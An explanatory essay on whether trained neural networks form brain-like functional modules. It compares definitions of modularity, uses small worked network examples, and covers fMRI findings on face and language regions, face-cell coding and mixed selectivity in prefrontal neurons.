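# Whether trained neural networks develop brain-like functional modules

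## What counts as a module

A module is a part of a larger system that does a job of its own. Neuroscientists often describe the human brain as a collection of such parts, with one region for recognising faces, another for detecting motion, and others for language. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating elements, and training adjusts the connections between them until the program performs a task well. In most networks nobody assigns jobs to the elements beforehand. Researchers have therefore asked whether training produces a division of labour anyway, and whether it resembles the brain's.

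Studies disagree about whether trained neural networks split into specialised parts or have almost every element contribute to almost everything. Part of the disagreement is factual, since the networks and tasks differ from one study to the next, but much of it comes from different uses of the word "module". Some researchers sort the connections into clusters, some switch elements off and watch which task fails, and others search for patterns of activity that spread across a whole layer. A single network can pass one of these tests while failing another. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compared modularity to artistic beauty, which people unanimously value although "nobody can say exactly what it means."

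Modularity also has different associations in different disciplines. According to Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, evolutionary biologists associate it with robustness and adaptability, neuroscientists with energy efficiency and specialisation, and AI researchers with abilities such as applying what a system has learned on one task to the next.

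### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function f. With inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, its activity is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). A common choice for f is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which maps every total to a value between −1 and 1. Units form layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called "hidden".

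Training sets the weights, which start at random values. In the introductory example in Yang and Wang's *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), the network receives images of single digits, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. For every weight, the training algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many small batches of examples. The designers choose the task, the layout and the algorithm, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this specifies how a model learns, not what it learns. Some engineers build modules in by hand, with explicit routes that send different inputs to different parts. The dispute is about networks without such routes, where researchers have to discover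 any modules that exist.

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of network. The simplest is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each unit takes input only from the previous layer and sends output only to the next. A convolutional network, designed for images, arranges its neurons in channels. All the neurons in a channel apply the same weights to different patches of the image, so the channel responds to one pattern wherever it appears, and it makes sense to count the whole channel as one unit.

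A recurrent network handles sequences by feeding its hidden units both the current input and the hidden layer's activity from the previous time step. Yang and Wang point out that one can unroll such a network in time and treat it as an MLP whose layers all share the same weights. Neuroscientists often train small recurrent networks on the tasks they give to laboratory animals, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting.

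Today's large language models are built on transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads carry information from the streams of other tokens into the current one, and MLP layers then work on the stream of a single token. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" into the stream of the token "Bridge", and an MLP layer combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each component adds its result back into the stream. Since all later components read from that same stream, a transformer's wiring diagram alone shows little about which components work together.

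### Three meanings of the word

A structural module is a group of units strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest. Researchers can look for one using only the weights, without running the network. Q, a popular score for how well a proposed grouping fits, compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance. For two equal groups with dense connections inside each, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, derive Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)], where p is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist. Q is 0 when all of these connections exist and ½, its maximum, when none do. Another score, the normalized cut (n-cut), is low when a network divides cleanly into groups.

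A functional module is a part of a system that is needed for one task, or one kind of task, but not for others. Its units can be adjacent or scattered through every layer, and the connections between them can be strong or weak. Whether a part counts as a module depends on which tasks are tested. For example, if a group of units is needed for addition but not for three other arithmetic tasks, later tests may show that it is also needed for long division.

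Under the remaining meaning, a module is a subspace of a layer's activity rather than a group of units. If a layer has 100 units, its activity at any moment is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units, such as "unit 1 and unit 2 rising together", and a set of directions spans a subspace. Two tasks might depend on different subspaces even though every unit contributes to both.

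Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) make this precise in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix to express the same information in new coordinates, then divide those coordinates into blocks for function A, function B and a remainder. To ablate function A in a recurrent network, they set its block to zero, convert back to the original coordinates and let the network continue running. If the matrix may only reorder the coordinates, each block is an ordinary group of units. If it may rotate them, a block can involve every unit in the layer. A looser version also allows the angles between the new axes to differ from right angles, within a set limit. The test is the same as for a functional module of units, but more things can count as a "part". This differs from superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has units,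 which concerns how features share space rather than whether two tasks can fail separately.

Philosophers and psychologists often use a stricter notion, which Jerry Fodor set out in 1983. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains, Fodor listed nine marks of a mental module, among them speed (half a second or less), automatic operation and a fixed neural basis. The most important mark is informational encapsulation, which means that while the system works, it has access only to its input and its own store of information, not to whatever else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the classic example, two lines of equal length, with arrowheads that point inwards on one and outwards on the other, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. None of the meanings above requires encapsulation. A group of units, or a subspace, can draw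 on information from the entire network and still serve a single task, and a structural module has few connections to the rest but no restriction on what passes through them. Fodor also expected modules to mature on an innate schedule, with experience triggering their development more than shaping it. Taken strictly, that would exclude nearly everything a network acquires in training.

### Selectivity, ablation and double dissociation

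Selectivity is a stronger response to one kind of input than to others. Suppose a unit has an average activity of 0.9 when a network receives pictures of faces and 0.3 when it receives pictures of chairs. A common index divides the difference by the sum, which here gives 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means a response to faces alone. (Many units respond to several variables at once, which researchers call mixed selectivity, and one index per unit easily hides this.)

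Selectivity is comparatively easy to measure, but it does not show that the network uses the unit for anything, because the next layer may give the unit's output a weight of zero. Béna and Goodman repeat a comparison by the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which a picture of a car's speedometer shows how fast the car is going but very little about what makes it go.

Researchers have to interfere with a part of a network to find out whether a task depends on it. Ablation means switching off chosen units, or replacing their activity with something uninformative, and then measuring what the network can no longer do. The equivalent in a brain is a lesion, usually caused by a stroke, injury or surgery. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ablation provides evidence that an element is necessary for a function, which correlation does not, though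 this evidence has its own limits.

Researchers can apply the same procedure to single weights. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) does this with an MLP with three hidden layers that had learned five calculations on binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The experimenters silenced one weight at a time and recorded how much the answer to each calculation changed, which gave every weight a profile of the tasks that depend on it.

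Even a clear failure after damage is ambiguous on its own. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes DY, a sales executive who had a haemorrhage at the back of the right hemisphere in 2001. Afterwards he did not recognise his wife or grandchildren, although his recognition of objects remained excellent. The haemorrhage may have destroyed machinery that serves only faces, or faces may simply be harder to recognise than other objects, so that any partial damage to a general-purpose visual system impairs face recognition first.

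A patient known as CK makes the second explanation much less plausible. CK had great trouble recognising everyday objects but could still identify faces. Together, CK and DY form a double dissociation: removing part X harms task A and spares task B, while removing part Y does the reverse. No single scale of difficulty can account for both patients. However, CK did badly with upside-down faces, which DY identified as well as healthy people of the same age. The two separable abilities may therefore be perceiving a whole configuration and picking out individual features, with recognising faces and recognising chairs relying on each to different degrees.

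### Structure without function, and the reverse

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much the meanings of "module" can differ. It receives two numbers, x and y, each between −10 and 10, and its two tasks are to compute x + y and x − y. Its four hidden units form two layers of two. Unit a₁ receives x and passes it to a₂, and unit b₁ receives y and passes it to b₂. These connections have a weight of 1, the connections between the a units and the b units have a weight of 0, and each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. One output unit adds a₂ and b₂, and the other subtracts b₂ from a₂.

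The hidden units form two perfect structural modules, but neither module is specific to one task. For x = 5 and y = 3, the correct sum and difference are 8 and 2. Without the a units the network gives 3 and −3, and without the b units it gives 5 and 5, so removing either module makes both answers wrong. Unit a₂ is perfectly selective, since its activity depends only on x, but neither task is to report x alone. If the tasks had been "report x" and "report y", the same two clusters would also have been functional modules.

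For the reverse case, the network has a single output and a third input, a cue c, which equals +1 on trials that ask for the sum and −1 on trials that ask for the difference. Its four hidden units form one layer of ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x + y + 10c − 10)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x − y + 10c − 10)
- h₃ = ReLU(x − y − 10c − 10)
- h₄ = ReLU(−x + y − 10c − 10)

The output is h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄. On a sum trial, the cue cancels the bias of −10 in h₁ and h₂, so that h₁ carries positive sums and h₂ carries negative ones, and it holds h₃ and h₄ at zero. On a difference trial, the two pairs swap roles. Every hidden unit has connections of size 1 to each number, 10 to the cue and 1 to the output, so a method that groups units by connection strength has no basis for pairing h₁ with h₂ rather than with h₃. Ablation does separate the pairs, because without h₁ and h₂ the network outputs 0 for every sum and gets every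 difference right, and the reverse happens without h₃ and h₄.

| Network | What the experimenter removes | Sum of 5 and 3 | Difference of 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | nothing | 8 | 2 |
| Two clusters | a₁ and a₂ | 3 | −3 |
| Two clusters | b₁ and b₂ | 5 | 5 |
| No clusters | nothing | 8 | 2 |
| No clusters | h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| No clusters | h₃ and h₄ | 8 | 0 |
| Two clusters | the direction "a₂ and b₂ rise together" | 0 | 2 |
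| Two clusters | the direction "a₂ rises as b₂ falls" | 8 | 0 |

The last two rows show the clustered network again, this time with directions as the parts. For the inputs 5 and 3, the units a₂ and b₂ have activities 5 and 3. Subtracting their average, 4, from both removes what they have in common and leaves 1 and −1. The sum output falls to 0 and the difference output stays at 2. Setting both units to their average instead keeps the sum output at 8 and reduces the difference output to 0. This is the same double dissociation as in the network without clusters, but here neither task has any hidden units to itself. Whether the clustered network has modules for addition and subtraction therefore depends entirely on whether a direction can count as a part.

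To be brain-like, a network must not only have distinct modules but also divide its work along the same lines as the brain. If human brains process faces separately from other objects, a brain-like network should too. A network that perfectly separates addition from subtraction is evidence of brain-like modules only if brains also separate them. Brain regions have physical locations, but the order of units within a layer of an MLP is arbitrary, so an MLP's modules can resemble the brain's only in which tasks share components and which don't.

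## Dedicated regions in the human brain and the dispute over them

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain divides its work. Those who argue for dedicated regions rely heavily on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Every few seconds, the scanner takes one reading from each voxel, a block of brain a few millimetres wide that contains a very large number of neurons.

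Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, argue that face perception has its own specialised network in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that this network is "not shared with many if any other cognitive functions." They claim this for at least one complex ability, so the claim would still hold if many other abilities turned out to have no dedicated region.

### How a localizer works

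Regions with the same function sit in slightly different places in different people. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare the problem to finding the Gulf Stream. The point where it leaves the American coast can shift a hundred kilometres north or south from one month to another, so sailors have to measure the water temperature to find it. When researchers align many brains to a standard map and average them, a voxel inside one person's face region can lie outside another's, so the average blurs the region into its neighbours.

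A localizer is a short scan that finds the region in each person separately. Researchers compare two kinds of input, such as faces and everyday objects, that engage the process of interest differently but are otherwise as similar as possible. They mark the voxels that respond reliably more to one kind, then use separate data to measure how those voxels respond to faces, objects and anything else they want to test. The separate data are essential because, among tens of thousands of voxels, some will respond more to faces in any one scan by chance. A researcher who picked those voxels and reported their responses from the same scan would mistake noise for a preference.

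Fixing the region in advance also cuts the number of statistical tests from tens of thousands to a handful, which makes small effects easier to detect. Critics point out that these regions have no sharp borders. Saxe and colleagues reply that Mount Fuji has no exact border either, and few people object to its having a name. They also accept that a localizer does not prove that a region is a real unit of the brain. Some regions in the frontal and parietal lobes respond during many different tasks, even though researchers can easily find them with a localizer. Researchers have since used localizers to look for face-selective units in vision networks and language-selective units in language models.

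### The fusiform face area

The best-known result of this method is a face-selective patch in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, found that the patch was significantly more active for faces than for assorted objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. In further tests, each in five people, it responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions of them, more to faces than to houses, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands. It still responded more to faces than to hands when people had to match each picture to the one before, a task that requires close attention to both. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that neither attention nor a general interest in human or animal forms could explain the pattern.

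An fMRI signal cannot show whether individual neurons share the preference of their voxel. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses* reports recordings from single neurons in the fusiform gyrus of two people. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 51 of 52 in one person and 110 of 127 in the other responded differently to faces and objects. Some of these neurons were in areas where fMRI had shown lower activity for faces, so the figures do not measure how many neurons prefer faces.

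The patient DY could recognise objects but not faces, which is evidence that some part of the brain is necessary for recognising faces in particular. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, count such selective deficits among the strongest evidence for modules in the visual system, alongside experiments that disturb a region with magnetic pulses, electric current or drugs. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), stimulating face-selective areas in humans and other primates distorts how faces look but not how other objects look. Stimulation gives more specific evidence than strokes do, because the experimenter chooses the site, whereas a stroke usually damages several neighbouring areas.

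### The language network and its neighbours

For language, the usual localizer compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of pronounceable non-words, such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe the areas it picks out, which lie in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. By "natural kind" they mean a grouping that exists in the brain and is not just convenient for researchers. The areas respond to spoken, written and signed language, during both comprehension and production. Their activity rises and falls together. Their layout differs from person to person but stays much the same in one person scanned years apart.

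In Fedorenko and colleagues' comparison, the language network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic input or task. Listening to music does not engage it, and arithmetic, logic puzzles and computer code produce little or no response. People with brain damage mostly confined to this network have aphasia, a loss of language, yet can retain mathematics, general reasoning and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. People often recover quickly from small injuries, which suggests some redundancy, and lasting deficits usually require extensive damage. After a stroke in early childhood, a language network can develop in the right hemisphere instead, with no discernible effect on behaviour.

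The boundaries of the language network do not match the divisions linguists draw. Every area in it responds both to word meanings and to how words combine, so no separate area handles grammar. The network responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a connected passage, so other parts of the brain must keep track of a story. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore treat the word "language" in the network's name as an approximation.

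The theory of mind network responds strongly when people reason about what somebody else believes or wants. Researchers usually locate it by comparing brain responses to stories about a person's false belief with responses to stories about an outdated photograph. The multiple demand network becomes active during many kinds of difficult task, so researchers locate it by comparing responses to hard and easy versions of a task. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, both networks show little or no response when people simply read or hear sentences.

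Kanwisher's group has also described regions in the frontal and parietal lobes for physical reasoning. These regions respond more when people judge which way a tower of blocks will fall than when they judge the blocks' colours. They overlap with the multiple demand network, so they are a weaker example of a dedicated system than the language areas. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) connect such systems to comprehension in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* They argue that fully understanding a sentence requires building a rich mental model of the situation it describes, as well as extracting its surface meaning.

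The multiple demand network complicates the idea of a dedicated region. It is distinct and easy to find, but nearly every difficult task engages it, so it is not a functional module for any one task.

### Reading categories from the rest of the cortex

The most influential challenge to dedicated visual regions came from an experiment that examined patterns of activity, whereas earlier studies had examined peaks. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) scanned six people while they viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, contains the fusiform face area. For each category, the researchers recorded the responses of all the voxels there that distinguished between categories, and treated those responses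 together as a pattern.

They made one set of patterns from the even-numbered scans and another from the odd-numbered ones. If chairs produce a distinct pattern, the even-scan pattern for chairs should correlate better with the odd-scan pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. These comparisons identified the right category 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Haxby and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94%. When they used only the small region that responded most to faces, they could still identify the category with 83% accuracy, better than chance for everything except shoes. They could also use the patterns for photographs to identify line drawings of the same things, so the information was not limited to crude properties such as brightness.

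They concluded that faces and objects have a distributed code, in which both weak and strong responses carry information. They compared this to colour vision, where small responses in the cells that compare yellow with blue determine whether a red looks slightly orange or slightly violet, even though the cells that compare red with green respond much more. Unlike separate regions for a few categories, a distributed code also explains how the brain can represent chairs and scissors, for which nobody has found a dedicated region.

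Defenders of dedicated regions reply that the brain does not necessarily use all the information present in its activity. Haxby and colleagues compared whole patterns across a wide stretch of cortex, but later brain areas may not make the same comparison. Prince and colleagues note that researchers still debate how much of this decodable information matters for recognition. The language network, for example, responds to some extent when healthy people judge the meaning of pictures. Fedorenko and colleagues report that patients with severe aphasia do the same task without impairment, so the response is apparently unnecessary for it.

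The distributed account has more trouble explaining the effects of brain damage. If the whole region helps to represent every category, it is unclear why an injury would ever impair the recognition of faces but not objects. Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that their results left this question open, though they doubted that damage restricted to one category's preferred region was enough to cause any of the known syndromes.

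Pattern analyses alone may not settle the dispute. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a computer model on six categories of photographs from an earlier fMRI study and analysed its activity as if it came from a scanner. The model reproduced both Haxby's findings and the contradictory findings of a 2002 study by Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher. If a single architecture can produce both sets of results, neither set is good evidence for one architecture over another.

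### Whether language is a separate system

The language network has attracted similar objections. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the localizer circular because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test the same regions for selectivity to language. They also object to averaging results over many voxels and many kinds of sentence. They argue that activity spreads across the entire brain when researchers separately examine particular aspects of language, such as different forms of syntax. On their view, the supposed language regions are hubs that coordinate a changing set of other regions, and only the hubs are active often enough to appear in the averaged results.

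The charge of circularity is the weaker of the two. Choosing voxels that prefer sentences to non-words guarantees nothing about how they will respond to music or arithmetic, and those responses could have turned out just as high. One area did fail such tests. The angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, passed the localizer and originally counted as part of the network, but it also responded strongly to meaningful material that was not language, and Fedorenko and colleagues no longer include it. (A critic could answer that a network looks more selective each time someone removes a member that does not fit.)

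Researchers can also find the language network without using a language task. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* (2020) first identified a candidate network in each person by finding areas whose activity rose and fell together, then tested it with sentences and non-words. The candidate network responded selectively to the meaningful sentences, while the networks next to it showed minimal or even reduced activity.

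The two sides are partly addressing different questions about averaging. Fedorenko (2025) replied that each region in an individual consists of tens of voxels, not the tens of thousands Drijvers and colleagues had described, and that single voxels respond consistently strongly across hundreds of sentences. Fedorenko added that many other areas are sensitive to meaning, but voxels in the language network respond to it only when it is expressed in language. This is a good answer to the suggestion that averaging creates the network's selectivity, but it does not rule out weaker or more variable contributions from other areas. Evidence from aphasia cannot rule them out either, because showing that other abilities survive without the language network does not show that language survives without the rest of the brain.

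Fedorenko and colleagues' review describes the language network as in constant exchange with systems for perception, movement and reasoning. Drijvers and colleagues ask whether the network could understand text if someone removed it and kept it in a vat, but their objection applies to a stronger claim than the review makes. In *Redefining language networks*, Forkel and Hagoort (2024) hold that no single cortical area can account for language, which depends on interactions across widespread networks and the fibres that connect them. That view is compatible with certain areas working only on language.

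MIT's *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought* describes language-responsive areas in the cerebellum and hippocampus as well as the cortex. Together, these areas occupy about 5% of the brain's volume, so the network spans distant regions but excludes most of the brain.

### Face cells

Face cells are neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. In macaque monkeys, they form clusters called face patches in the inferotemporal cortex, a large area for recognising objects. They are the obvious candidates for neurons that belong to a dedicated system, if any do. Researchers can record from them individually, so the argument does not depend on fMRI, which might miss relevant details.

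Cells in face patches could respond to faces because they are specialised for faces alone, or because they respond to general visual features that are abundant in faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, support the second explanation. They recorded from cells in and around face patches while monkeys looked at hundreds of objects, and found that a cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape did not account for this relationship. The researchers conclude that each cell is tuned to a direction in a general space of object features, and that faces lie far along that direction.

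Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and their co-authors (2022) note that face cells also respond partially to clocks, fruit and single eyes, and argue that the cells are tuned to visual features rather than to the category "face".

The human face area gives a similar result. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks from scratch to predict how voxels in several selective regions would respond to a picture. The network for the face area was given no category labels, but its units became head detectors. When Khosla and Wehbe left out every image containing a region's preferred category, the networks still mostly developed the same selectivity. A region's responses to other pictures therefore carry much of the information needed to predict its preferred category. Across the whole ventral visual stream, only a few categories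 (chiefly faces, bodies, text and food) had many selective voxels. That fits a brain with a few specialised areas better than one with an area for every kind of object, even if the filters in those areas are general.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested the two accounts by tracking the cells' responses over time. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds, and described every image with 60 numbers taken from AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to classify objects. They modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum, r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀, where the f values describe the image and the c values give the cell's "preferred axis", the direction in which its response increases fastest. If a cell uses one general code, its axis should be the same whether the researchers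 calculate it from faces or objects.

Averaged over the whole response, a cell's axis calculated from objects was essentially unrelated to its axis calculated from faces. Across cells, the object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many different directions. Neither axis could predict the responses used to calculate the other.

The mismatch arose because the face axis changed over time. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the face axis was aligned with the object axis, as expected under a general code. At about 100 milliseconds, it shifted across the population in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of the cells in one face patch, the axis clearly reversed direction along the two main dimensions of the object space, and the cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces. The axis for other objects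 stayed the same throughout.

A simplified cell with invented numbers shows the effect of such a change. Each image has two values, one for how face-like it is and one for how narrow its main shape is. The cell's firing rate, in spikes per second, is 5 plus the weighted sum of these values. At first the weights are 2 and 0, so two faces with values (4, 1) and (4, 2) both produce a rate of 13, while a shoe with values (0, 1) produces 5. The rate differs between faces and the shoe but not between the two faces. After the switch, the weights for faces are −0.5 and 3, so the same faces produce 6 and 9. The shoe still produces 5 because the weights for objects have not changed.

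Shi and colleagues interpret the change as a move from detecting a face to working out whose face it is. Faces reconstructed from the later responses were more recognisable than those from the earlier ones, provided that the reconstruction used enough cells. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. Strong activity alone did not trigger the change, because pictures of animal bodies without faces sometimes activated the cells more strongly than real faces and did not produce it. Some degraded faces produced the change despite evoking weak responses.

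Face cells use a general code for every object, but their response to faces later changes to a code that appears only for faces and contains the detail needed to tell individuals apart. Supporters of the general account can cite the first code, and supporters of dedicated machinery can cite the second. Averaging over the whole response period, as Shi and colleagues did at first, mixes the two. Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist who did not take part in the study, told The Transmitter that the two theories "were looking at the same thing" at different times.

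Shi and colleagues say that their results resolve the debate, but two of their findings leave room for disagreement. Many neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for the images they preferred, though usually less strongly and consistently. The switch may therefore be a common operation of the inferotemporal cortex that is strongest for faces, and the code could be specific to faces even if the mechanism that produces it is not. The evidence for better discrimination comes from decoders that the experimenters trained, while the monkeys only looked at the pictures. The objection to Haxby's experiment applies here too, because the animal may not use the information that a decoder can extract. Stimulation provides more direct evidence of use, and it favours the dedicated account, because disturbing face patches distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects.

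## Neurons that respond to many things at once

Face cells have an obvious label, even if their code changes within a tenth of a second, but many other neurons don't. Mixed selectivity is common in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where a single neuron can respond to a combination of what an animal has seen, which task it is doing and what it is about to do. If most neurons are like this, an area of cortex may have no specialised parts, even if the area as a whole is specialised.

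### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixtures

Suppose a task uses pictures that differ in two yes-or-no variables. Let a = 1 if the picture is red and 0 if it is not, and let b = 1 if it is round and 0 if it is not. A neuron's firing rate r can depend on these variables in several ways:

- Pure selectivity: r = r₀ + c₁a
- Linear mixed selectivity: r = r₀ + c₁a + c₂b
- Nonlinear mixed selectivity: r = r₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, where c₃ is not zero

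Here r₀ is the neuron's baseline rate and the c values are constants. In a linear mixture, redness adds the same amount whether or not the picture is round. With r₀ = 5, c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 2, a picture that is both red and round produces 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 spikes per second. If c₃ = 6, it produces 17, which is 6 more than the baseline plus the separate effects of redness and roundness. For variables with more than two values, a response is also nonlinear if it is not the sum of one part that depends only on a and another that depends only on b.

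Averages can completely hide a nonlinear response. For example, a neuron might fire 10 spikes per second when a picture is red or round but not both, and 2 otherwise. It would average 6 for red pictures and 6 for all others, and also 6 for round pictures and 6 for all others. A selectivity index would be 0 for both color and shape, although the neuron's activity depends on both.

### Fourteen sortings out of sixteen

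Nonlinear mixtures matter because of how other neurons can use them. The simplest model of a receiving neuron is a linear readout, which outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ.

If the readout receives input from two pure neurons, r₁ = a and r₂ = b, the four kinds of picture lie at the corners of a square. A sorting assigns "yes" or "no" to each corner, so there are 2⁴ = 16 sortings. A linear readout in effect draws a straight line across the plane and answers "yes" on one side. It can produce 14 of the 16 sortings: 2 that give all four corners the same answer, 8 that separate one corner from the other three, and 4 that separate two neighbouring corners from the other two.

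The two sortings it cannot make are "exactly one is true", which logicians call XOR, and its opposite. For XOR, a picture that is neither red nor round gives a total of 0 and must get "no", so θ cannot be negative. A picture that is only red or only round must get "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must each be more than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ, and therefore more than θ, so a picture that is both red and round also gets "yes" when it should get "no". The opposite sorting fails by the same argument with the inequalities reversed.

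A third neuron with linear mixed selectivity, r₃ = a + b, does not help, because giving it a weight is the same as adding that weight to both of the other weights. A neuron that responds to the product, r₃ = ab, lifts one corner of the square out of the plane. The readout can then solve XOR by computing r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ and applying a threshold of ½.

| Picture | r₁ = a | r₂ = b | r₃ = ab | r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ |
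|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither red nor round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Round only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All 16 sortings are now possible, because if the desired answers for the four rows are n, p, q and s, each 0 or 1, the total n + (p − n)r₁ + (q − n)r₂ + (n + s − p − q)r₃ equals the desired answer in every row.

The dimensionality of the code is the number of axes needed to locate all the points, and adding the product neuron raised it from 2 to 3. The gap grows quickly with more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 situations, but pure neurons can spread them over only 10 dimensions. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) therefore argue that highly specialised neurons prevent a linear readout from producing many responses that depend on several variables at once. This argument applies to neurons specialised for single variables,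 but four neurons that each responded to just one row of the table would be even more specialised and would also make all 16 sortings possible.

### The price in noise and generalisation

Nonlinear mixing can make a readout more sensitive to noise. Suppose the activity of each neuron in the table fluctuates independently by a typical amount s. A readout for "red" uses only r₁, so its total also fluctuates by s. The XOR readout adds three signals and doubles one of them, so its total fluctuates by s√(1² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.45s. The totals for "yes" and "no" are 1 apart in both cases, so the XOR readout tolerates less than half as much noise. Johnston, in a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that mixed codes can still be reliable in sensory systems.

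Generalisation can suffer more severely. In the code with one neuron for each row, a readout trained to report "red" using only pictures that are not round learns to rely on the neurons for "red only" and "neither". Both are silent when a round picture appears, so the readout cannot tell whether the picture is red. Pure neurons avoid this problem because r₁ signals redness whatever the shape.

The three-neuron code in the table has both advantages. During training on pictures that are not round, only r₁ varies, so the readout learns to use r₁ and still works on round pictures. The product neuron is still available for XOR. Real brains may use a similar compromise. Walters (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre frontal cortex*, describes work by Silvia Bernardi and colleagues, who found that these two areas encode task variables in a format that helps an animal generalise.

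### Monkeys that had to remember two objects

The best-known evidence for this account comes from Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who analysed recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember them in order. In recognition trials, they saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched. In recall trials, they saw three objects and had to look at the two they remembered, in the right order. There were four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second, and two tasks, which made 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

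Many of the 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in recall trials where object C had come first.

Rigotti and colleagues then added noise to the data so that each neuron's average response was the same in both tasks. This removed ordinary task selectivity from individual neurons, but a decoder that used the whole population could still identify the task. Its accuracy started at chance and rose as the trial progressed and the monkey had more to remember. The task information was therefore in the pattern of activity across neurons, which makes this a distributed code in a strong sense.

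There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups. The researchers estimated how many of these a linear readout could make from the activity after the second object. The estimate reached the maximum, equivalent to 24 dimensions, while simulated pure neurons with the same amount of noise reached fewer than 8 dimensions. Part of the estimate is an extrapolation, because for populations larger than 237 the researchers created extra neurons by swapping the object labels in the real data. The neurons typically responded in many conditions, so narrow tuning to single conditions did not explain the result.

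The dimensionality also predicted mistakes. In the recall task, which has 12 conditions, it was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part. They suggest that nonlinear mixtures are both the most useful responses for a readout and the most fragile.

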